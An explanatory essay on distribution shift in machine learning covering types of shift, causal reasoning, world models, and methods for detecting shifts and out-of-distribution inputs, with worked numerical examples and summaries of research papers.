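# Does adapting to distribution shift require an AI system to model context, causes and motives?

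## What a distribution shift is and what modelling the world could mean

Designers of machine-learning systems usually assume that the data a system receives in use will come from the same probability distribution as the examples it learned from. When the data comes from a different distribution, the system faces a distribution shift. A typical case is a speech recogniser trained on clean studio recordings and then used in a noisy kitchen. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution and data from any other distribution out-of-distribution.

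People often cope with an unfamiliar situation by working out where they are, what causes what, and what the other people involved want. It is an open question whether an AI system must do something similar or can adapt without it, given enough varied training. The disagreement is partly about the facts, but a good part of it comes from people using "shift", "adapt" and "model" to mean different things.

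### Four ways the data can change

Write X for the input a system receives and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pair of input and answer, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the chance of each answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the chance of each input given the answer. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

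In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian is the same. Pure covariate shifts are rarer than they seem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses body height as an example, because the distribution of heights has changed over the last century while the proportion of men to women has not. But if both sexes grew taller, a person of 175 centimetres is more likely to be a woman now than a hundred years ago, so P(Y|X) has also changed for a system that predicts sex from height.

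In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose that in both summer and winter, 80% of a clinic's flu patients cough, as do 20% of its other patients. The share of patients with flu rises from 10% in summer to 50% in winter. The probability that a coughing patient has flu is then 31% in summer and 80% in winter, so a system that learned the summer figure will miss many flu cases in winter.

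Concept shift, strictly defined, is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed, so the same input calls for a different answer. A man photographed in a polo shirt is suitably dressed if the occasion is a barbecue and badly dressed if it is a funeral. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces this kind of shift to classes that people define relative to some frame of reference. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model estimates. Many concept shifts arise, as in the polo shirt example, because the input leaves out relevant circumstances. If each photograph came with a note of the occasion, the note would be part of the input and P(Y|X) would stay the same, so a move from barbecues to funerals would be only a covariate shift.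 "Context" here means the unobserved circumstances, such as the occasion, that determine which relation between inputs and answers currently holds.

A semantic shift brings inputs that belong to none of the classes known from training. A driving system that was never trained on bicycles has no correct class to assign to one, however good its estimates are, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that it should make no prediction. The term's meaning varies across the literature. Hodge and colleagues, for instance, count both label shift and concept shift as "semantic".

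### Causes and interventions

The four definitions describe how the data differ but not why, and the cause of a shift often determines what will happen next.

A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables influence which, together with probabilities. It can be used to predict what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. Such a change is called an intervention, and setting X to x is written do(X = x). The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses a graph in which Z influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. For example, Z could be the severity of a patient's illness, X whether the patient gets a drug, and Y whether the patient recovers. The joint distribution factors into P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X,Z), where each variable is conditioned on the variables that influence it.

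To work out the effect of an intervention on X, one strikes out the factor P(X|Z), because severity no longer decides who gets the drug, and leaves the other factors alone. Summing over Z gives Pearl's formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

An invented example shows how much this can differ from the ordinary conditional probability. Half of the patients are severely ill, and doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without. In the hospital's records, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful. The formula gives 70% recovery if everyone gets the drug and 60% if nobody does. A system trained on records that omit severity predicts treated patients' recovery well as long as doctors keep prescribing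 the drug in the same way. If the hospital starts treating everybody, the system's prediction of 58% is twelve percentage points too low, although the drug works just as it did before.

Even a cleverer learner could not have predicted this from X and Y alone. A graph with a single arrow from drug to recovery fits P(X,Y) perfectly, as does the graph in which severity also affects both. They differ only in what they predict under an intervention, 58% in one case and 70% in the other. Even the direction of an arrow can be impossible to determine from the data. The clinic's summer table of flu and coughs fits a graph in which flu causes coughing and one in which coughing causes flu equally well. If the second graph were right, a cough syrup that stopped all coughing would cut the flu rate from 10% to under 3%. Nobody believes that, but the reason is not in the table. Measuring more variables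 does not necessarily help. Pearl points out that his three-variable graph has an arrow between every pair, so no observation of the three variables could refute it.

Many shifts are interventions in this sense. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) include moving the objects in an image and adding noise to the inputs. Selection bias, where the process that picks the cases changes, does not fit the definition naturally, and neither do changes in which variables exist.

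### Noticing, judging and acting

Distribution shift became a standard topic in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists research problems. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poor design, and it uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five ways of causing them. In one example of distribution shift, the robot has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, and it uses them in an office. In another, the office has pets, which the robot has never seen before, and it tries to wash them with soap.

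Besides poor performance, they worried that a system under shift is often wrong with high confidence, so nothing signals the error. Several of them had seen this overconfidence when training speech recognisers. If a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the case isn't flagged for a doctor. A safety check that relies on a trained model can fail at the same time, also without warning.

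Amodei and colleagues therefore asked for a system that often performs well on the new distribution and recognises when it performs badly. They treated what to do next as a separate question. This gives three tasks that people often treat as one: noticing that the data have changed, telling whether the change harms performance, and acting well afterwards.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. New carpets in the office change nearly every image the robot receives, which is easy to notice and may be harmless. In a strict concept shift, the inputs arrive in the same proportions as before but the system's answers are now wrong, so no test on the inputs alone can detect the change. A system may also be able to detect harm without being able to repair it. Amodei and colleagues describe methods that estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data, and such a method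 would be working correctly if it reported a very large error on data the model cannot predict correctly. Acting well sometimes only requires asking a human, though Amodei and colleagues caution that there may be no time to ask, or no obvious question to ask.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples so that those resembling the new conditions count for more. Each example's weight is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. This works if P(Y|X) has stayed the same and the two distributions are close (otherwise a handful of examples get enormous weights). But whoever deploys the system typically has few or no correct answers from the new conditions, and without them nobody can check that P(Y|X) is unchanged. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption "untestable" and single that out as a safety problem because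 it can lead to silent failure.

They also remarked that a shift is, in some sense, a particular type of counterfactual, an answer to what would have happened if the world had been different in a certain way. They offered this as a viewpoint that some of them had found helpful, and did not prove it. If it is right, the statistics of the old world will not be enough in general, for the reason given in the hospital example. Knowing the causes may not be enough either. A robot could have a flawless model of what soap and water do to a cat and still wash the cat, because it lacks the information that the people in the office would mind.

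### What counts as a model of the world

The term "world model" lacks a precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, it usually means a model inside the system that predicts how an environment changes and how the agent's actions affect those changes. According to *World Models* (2026), it needs to represent only as much of the world as useful prediction and control require. People use the term for at least three different claims.

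In the weakest sense, a system models the world if its choices contain information about what its actions lead to, whatever goes on inside it. This is a behavioural model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice carries information about which option is more likely to succeed. An outsider who gives it enough choices like this can work out the probabilities of what follows from each action. A gigantic lookup table with a good action for every situation and goal would also have a behavioural model.

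The claim that a system has an internal model is stronger, because it requires something inside the system to represent the world and help produce the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate stage that corresponds to the robot's position on a floor plan, and if that position is enough to determine the movement. They add conditions to rule out cases where the correspondence is a trivial by-product of the data or the task. Their definition covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work, so finding the floor plan inside the network does not show that the robot can predict what happens when somebody moves the sofa.

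Explicit reasoning about causes is the most demanding kind of modelling. The system works directly with causal statements, like the "inference engine" that Pearl describes. The engine takes a causal graph, a question and some data, and returns a formula and an estimate, or reports failure when the assumptions and data are not enough to answer the question.

A system may have a behavioural model even if it clearly does no explicit reasoning, and evidence for the behavioural claim is not evidence for explicit reasoning. Quite a few arguments about whether AI systems "really" model the world would be shorter if people said which of these they meant.

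### Pearl and Brooks

Pearl argues that human-level AI needs causal reasoning and that learning from data alone will not supply it. He ranks questions on three levels, from lowest to highest: association (what we can infer from one observation about another), intervention (what happens if we act) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had we acted differently). We cannot answer a question at a higher level using only information from a lower one. For example, a shop's sales records do not show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises happened under other conditions. Robustness to distribution shift, Pearl writes, "requires a causal model of the environment", because associations are not enough to identify which mechanisms a change has affected.

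The ranking is mathematically sound, and it limits what anyone can conclude from passive observation, however large the data set. How much it limits a learning machine depends on whether the machine only observes. Pearl notes that randomised trials supply information about interventions and that children get it by playing with things. A system that acts and sees the results can get it the same way. Richens and Everitt add that deep learning can exploit many regularities besides causal assumptions, which may be enough in many real settings. But they also prove that an agent that adapts to a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned a causal model.

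The opposite starting point is older and comes from robotics. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, looked back at machines such as Shakey and the Cart, which sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, and used the model to plan. They were very slow. The Cart also failed under a distribution shift: when the sun moved, the moving shadows disrupted its estimate of its own position. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) concluded that "The world is its own best model." His robots kept consulting their sensors instead of an internal map, and he reported that the first of them did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. He wanted robots that work equally well when visitors walk through, when somebody rearranges the furniture, and when the sensors drift out of calibration. On this view, a detailed internal model is a liability under shift because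 it can become out of date.

This is a serious argument, and it is strongest when the change is easy to see and a mistake would do little harm. A robot that sees a chair in its path can avoid it without having predicted that it would be there. But its sensors do not show the consequences of actions it has not yet taken, and testing an action to find out could harm the cat. Brooks believed that his approach could extend to all of intelligence, but he called that an empirical question and warned against assuming that either approach is necessary.

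The two positions do not conflict on every point. Brooks rejected complete internal models and symbolic reasoning, but he accepted that an observer can properly speak of a robot's beliefs and goals even when no symbols inside it correspond to them. That leaves room for a model defined by behaviour. Richens and colleagues hold that the later success of agents trained without an explicit model has largely supported Brooks, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents may learn implicit models anyway. If they do, Pearl may be closer to the truth about what these systems end up containing, even if Brooks was right about how to build them.

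## Noticing that the data have changed, and telling whether it matters

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier whose only input is whether a patient has a fever (X = 1) or not (X = 0). It predicts that the patient has a particular infection (Y = 1) exactly when there is a fever. In the training data, half of the patients had the infection. 90% of the infected patients had a fever, as did 30% of the others, so 60% of all patients had one. The classifier was right 80% of the time. Some months later, 80% of the patients have a fever, and nobody has tested any of them for the infection yet. The clinic can easily tell that something has changed, but it is much harder to find out whether the classifier has become worse.

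### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The usual tool for noticing a change is a two-sample test. It assumes that both batches of inputs come from the same distribution, and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If six of ten old patients and eight of ten new ones have a fever, that probability is nearly one half, which is no reason for alarm. If 60 of 100 old patients and 80 of 100 new ones have a fever, it is about 0.3%. Designers set a threshold for this probability in advance, commonly 5%, which is also how often they will get a false alarm when nothing has changed.

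Another method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Engineers mix equal numbers of both, train on one half of the mixture and test on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier will be no more accurate than a coin flip. In the clinic, the most accurate classifier labels every patient with a fever "new" and everyone else "old", which is right 60% of the time. Engineers can also look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels "new" to get an idea of how they differ from the old ones.

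Neither method needs correct answers for the new inputs, or any information about what a fever is.

Photographs are harder to compare because each one consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried many combinations of tests on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Among other changes, they added noise to the test images, rotated and zoomed them, and removed some examples of one class. Then they counted how often each method flagged a change at the 5% threshold.

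The best method overall reused the image classifier, which outputs ten probabilities for each image, one per class. The method runs a separate two-sample test on each of the ten numbers and raises an alarm if any p-value falls below a tenth of the usual threshold. The threshold is stricter because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm. This method detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000, while the classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 1%, 21% and 67%. The best method detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to reach the same rate for small ones. Surprisingly, its separate tests did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that compares all the numbers jointly by checking whether inputs resemble their own batch more than the other batch.

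Testing each input separately can miss a shift that affects the model. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) simulated a shift in which two numerical inputs became correlated while each one's own distribution stayed the same. The model was predicting the product of the two inputs, and the correlation affected its behaviour. Yet tests on the individual inputs found nothing, even with 50,000 samples from before the shift and 50,000 from after. The paper's own detector measures how much each input contributed to each prediction, then trains a classifier to tell old contributions from new ones. It clearly detected the shift. This approach also avoids alarms about inputs that the model ignores.

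### Alarms about harmless changes

Even a change in how the model behaves may do no harm. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers. In training, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and later the ranges swap. The contributions of both inputs are now completely different, but the sums are still right.

Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts in real images. They used photographs of 100 objects from all sides, with views from one half of the circle as old data and views from the other half as new data. They got a clear alarm, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. They also got an alarm on the original MNIST collection, whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this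 difference was harmless too.

Current monitors still have this problem. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which take a table of labelled examples and predict the answers for new rows without further training. They applied 15 existing monitoring signals to 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. A monitor based on MMD caught at least 91% of the affected batches on six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless ones. One of the harmless shifts, in census data used to predict income, raised accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 signals raised an alarm every time.

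Their own monitor, CALD, is designed to respond to harm. It briefly retrains the last part of the network with two goals: to keep getting a small set of labelled old examples right, and to contradict the network's original predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the old data, these goals conflict and the loss on the old examples stays high, but if it is very different, the network can achieve both. An unusually low loss on the old examples therefore triggers the alarm. On one of the two PFNs they tested, CALD caught at least 99% of affected batches on six harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh. It correctly raised no alarm at least 76% of the time on four harmless shifts, but gave a false alarm every time on two others. These figures may slightly overstate CALD's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the retraining for each data set using known examples of the shift,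 though they report similar average performance with a fixed setting.

They also explain why no monitor of this type can be perfect. The change in accuracy depends only on how much the new data favour inputs the model gets wrong, whereas the monitor responds to changes anywhere in the input space. The monitor does not cover label shift or concept shift. D3M, a related monitor introduced in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), also has statistical guarantees only under certain assumptions. The clinic shows why some assumption is unavoidable.

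### Three explanations for the same data

Perhaps a new receptionist has started sending home five out of every eight patients who have no fever. This raises the proportion with a fever from 60% to 80%. Among patients with a fever, 75% have the infection, the same as before, and among the others 12.5% do. P(Y|X) has not changed, so this is a covariate shift, and the classifier's accuracy falls slightly:

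0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 77.5%

Or perhaps there is an outbreak. The infection causes fever as often as it always did, so P(X|Y) has not changed and this is a label shift. The proportion q of infected patients must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.8, which gives q = 5/6. The classifier is right about 90% of infected patients and 70% of the others, so its accuracy rises:

5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.7 ≈ 86.7%

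The thermometer could instead be faulty and show a fever in half of the patients who don't have one. The patients are the same as before, but the classifier now classifies 95% of the infected patients correctly and only 35% of the others, so its accuracy drops to 65%.

| What happened | Patients with the infection | Infected among those with a fever reading | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training data) | 50% | 75% | 80% |
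| Receptionist sends people home | 62.5% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Outbreak | 83.3% | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Faulty thermometer | 50% | 59.4% | 65% |

In all three cases, 80% of the classifier's inputs are fever readings, so no analysis of the inputs alone can tell the cases apart. The classifier's confidence cannot distinguish them either. If it reports 75% confidence for patients with a fever and 87.5% for the others, both of which match its accuracy on the training data, its average confidence on the new patients is 77.5% in every case. That average matches its actual accuracy only if the receptionist is responsible for the change.

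The clinic's response should also depend on the explanation, since a faulty thermometer needs replacing but an outbreak may require no change to the classifier. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent monitors for not connecting their alarms to any response procedure.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the old distribution of inputs and answers exactly, and also the new distribution of inputs, we can determine the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for the new P(Y|X). Suppose two versions of P(Y|X) are possible. For any input on which they differ, some answer is more probable under the first version than under the second. A classifier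 that picks such an answer wherever the versions differ is more accurate if the first version is true than if the second is, and we cannot tell from the data which version is true. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

If we assume either covariate shift or label shift, only one P(Y|X) is possible, though for covariate shift this holds only if the new inputs all fall within the range of the old ones. But a method that is right under one assumption will be wrong under the other. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule an assumption out. If 95% of the clinic's patients had a fever, an outbreak could not be the whole explanation, because only 90% of infected patients get a fever. Usually, though, the data are compatible with several explanations.

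### Which assumptions are causal

People usually assume a covariate shift or a label shift for causal reasons. If X causes Y and something outside changes how often X occurs, the process that produces Y from X stays the same, so the shift is a covariate shift. If Y causes X and something changes how often Y occurs, it is a label shift. Rabanser and colleagues credit Schölkopf and colleagues with connecting the type of shift to the direction of causation.

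Knowing the direction of causation isn't enough, however, because infection causes fever in all three of the clinic's cases. The cases differ in what changed: who gets to see a doctor, who is ill, or how the clinic takes temperatures. The details of the change matter too. If the receptionist also considered how ill people look, the proportion of infected patients among those with a fever would change, and the estimate of 77.5% would be wrong. But the AI system doesn't have to contain any of this knowledge, since somebody could ask the receptionist.

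Faulty measurements are easy to misclassify. Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults and a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift. But covariate shift, strictly defined, leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and these errors often change it because the same reading now comes from different patients.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter, using data from a music streaming service and a model that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded listening time may drop because people listen less, in which case more of them will cancel, or because the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros. The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model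 catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

Reweighting the old examples, which assumes covariate shift, gave an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed and 0.16 when the matching had failed. Optimal transport, which assumes that the recorded inputs have moved while the true answers stayed the same, gave errors of 0.41 and 0.05 in the same two cases. When both problems occurred together, the error was 0.11 for reweighting and 0.36 for optimal transport. Assuming that the score had not changed would have given a smaller error of 0.06.

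They propose keeping records of what the software did to the data, such as whether each match succeeded and how old each figure is. They then reproduce the known faults on old labelled data and reweight that data using only inputs the faults did not affect. When values were missing from the cancellation data, this method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. In these tests, the method was given correct information about which faults had occurred, which engineers won't always have.

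Some methods estimate accuracy on new data well without any explicit assumption about what changed. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the proportion of old inputs above it equals the model's known accuracy. They then use the proportion of new inputs above the same threshold as the estimate of the new accuracy. On naturally occurring variations of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average error was only 0.8 percentage points. But the error was 18.3 points on one data set in which the classes stayed the same but their members came from unfamiliar subgroups, as if a class of dogs contained only new breeds. The method relies on confidence and correctness staying related as they were on the old data, which is an assumption about the shift even though it isn't stated in terms of causes.

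### Getting a few labels

One objection is that the clinic can test some patients instead of guessing. Out of 50 new patients with a fever reading, about 38 would have the infection if the receptionist is responsible, 47 if there is an outbreak, and 30 if the thermometer is faulty. Testing those 50 is usually enough to identify an outbreak. Testing 400 patients at random would give the classifier's accuracy to within about four percentage points, without anyone needing to know why the data had changed.

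This objection mostly holds where correct answers are quick and cheap to get. Rabanser and colleagues found that they could estimate accuracy on the new data well by labelling only a hundredth to a thousandth of the samples. They suggested labelling the inputs that most clearly belong to the new data. This finds problems quickly, but these inputs are not a random sample, so accuracy on them can differ from accuracy on the whole batch.

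Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct answers with many guessed ones. A second model, which may be a poor one, guesses the answers for the unlabelled inputs. In its simplest form, the estimate of the monitored model's error is:

error on the unlabelled inputs, judged by the guesses + (true error on the labelled inputs − error on the same inputs, judged by the guesses)

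If the guesses make the model look five points better than it is on the labelled inputs, the term in brackets adds the five points back. The estimate is correct on average however bad the guesses are, but good guesses make it more precise. The monitor raises an alarm when the average error since deployment almost certainly exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of a false alarm without assuming any particular kind of shift. They point out that monitors that use no labels need hard-to-check assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their guarantee does not cover how quickly an alarm will come. Because the monitor tracks an average over the whole period since deployment, a sudden failure after a long good period may take some time to show.

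The method also needs some correct answers from every monitoring period, and these can arrive too late or not at all. In medicine they are often delayed, costly or unavailable, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Leest and colleagues mention fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loan defaults, which happen months after the decision to lend. If the bank rejects an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

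In such cases the estimate must rest on assumptions about what changed, and even a careful estimate can miss a serious problem. Leest and colleagues followed their cancellation model through twelve weeks of data, with correct answers arriving after 37 days. Their method was more accurate on average than ordinary reweighting, but it missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The cause is unknown. The answers that would have revealed the deterioration were not due until after the twelve weeks ended.

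## Detecting a single unfamiliar input

The methods in the previous section compare batches of inputs. But a driving system that encounters a kangaroo for the first time has to detect the problem before it can collect a batch. An out-of-distribution detector therefore has to judge each input by itself.

Detection works only for shifts that are visible in individual inputs. None of the clinic's three explanations involves such a shift, because a fever reading is an ordinary input whether the cause is an outbreak or a faulty thermometer. Detection is most useful under semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the known classes.

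### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. A high score is supposed to mean that the input is familiar. Designers can set the threshold using only familiar data, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. If the AUROC is below 0.5, the detector tends to score unfamiliar inputs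 higher than familiar ones.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number f_c for each class c, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these:

p(c|x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

s(x) = max_c p(c|x)

If a classifier for cats and dogs gives 98% to "cat", its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.98. The lowest possible score is 0.5, when both classes get 50%. The probabilities have to add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves nothing for "neither". Logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog give a score of 0.98, and so do logits of −1 and −5, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. MSP therefore measures how clearly the classifier prefers one known class to the others. It may be very high for an airplane that happens to have a feature that distinguishes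 cats from dogs.

The Mahalanobis score uses the features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the logits. Write e(x) for the features of an input, μ_c for the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. The score is:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

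With only one feature, the Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, divided by the variance. An input four units from the nearest average scores −4 if the standard deviation is 2, and −64 if it is 0.5. The score measures how unusual the features are, so an unfamiliar image with ordinary features will pass as familiar.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

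A detector needs to estimate how probable it is that an input comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot provide this estimate, because a classifier trained only on the known classes often lacks the necessary information. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. The training task did not require any feature that separates dogs from cats, and when they gave the network images of dogs, the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

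A network with three classes has to learn very little, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside those 1,000 classes), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures (surfaces and patterns). For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that distinguishes the network's features for ImageNet photographs from its features for unfamiliar images. A real detector gets no such training, since nobody knows beforehand what the unfamiliar inputs will be. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That claim is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

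Even if the features contain the right information, it is mixed with a lot of irrelevant information. To measure how much this matters, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the best-performing number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256). This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they could only choose the directions because they already had the unfamiliar images, and the choice did not transfer to other datasets. In one network, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

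MSP gives low scores to some familiar photographs because they show objects from several classes and the classifier splits its probability among them. The AUROC for telling such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. MSP also gives high scores to some unfamiliar images. On pictures of striped surfaces, MSP and similar methods did about as well as chance.

A threshold that passed 95% of familiar images also passed 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with these error rates will raise about 34 correct alarms and 495 false ones in every 10,000 inputs.

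Li and colleagues found something similar in text using BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on text like its training data. When they gave it sentences from image captions, at least 95% passed the same kind of threshold, which is no better than random scores would do. It is debatable whether this is a failure, because the captions call for the same three possible answers, and flagging them would be unhelpful if BART answers correctly.

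### Ensembles, outliers and an extra class

One popular remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of networks with different starting points, and see where they disagree. Their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Li and colleagues object that more training images of airplanes, dogs and trucks reduce epistemic uncertainty without making a kangaroo any more familiar. They showed this with a related method that keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of a network's last layer instead of a single setting. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to an ordinary network's.

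The experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles than against the method it used. Enough data will determine the parameters of one linear layer, but large networks can make the same predictions on every training image and different ones on other kinds of images, so some useful uncertainty could remain. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) reports that networks detect unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches do when they assign belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. But a network can be unsure which known class is right without having evidence that none of them is.

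Outlier exposure gives the network examples of unfamiliar images during training and teaches it to assign every class the same probability on them. It minimises:

loss on the known classes + α × (loss on the outliers, with equal probabilities as the target)

The weight α sets how much the outliers count. When Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network, it improved the detection of most unfamiliar datasets but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from natural photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a covariate shift, such as noise or blur. This tradeoff is bad for a system that mostly receives images of familiar objects in poor conditions.

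Designers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later, and often nobody can know in advance what those will be.

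### Why modelling the inputs does not rescue detection

Unlike a classifier, which learns what distinguishes its classes, a generative model learns P(X), the distribution of the inputs. It therefore seems natural to flag any input to which the model assigns a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a generative model's likelihoods can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The researchers suggested that the models capture low-level statistics of images rather than what the images show. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same problem in normalizing flows, a type of generative model.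 A flow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits because it had learned correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to clothing.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) gives AUROC values for another type of model, also trained on pictures of clothing:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for image complexity | Frequency-regularised model |
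|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

With likelihood alone, the digit gets a higher likelihood than the item of clothing in about five out of six pairs. Correcting for complexity fixes this but makes detection of scenes and noise much worse. The frequency-regularised model does well on all four collections, so the problem can be fixed for a given set.

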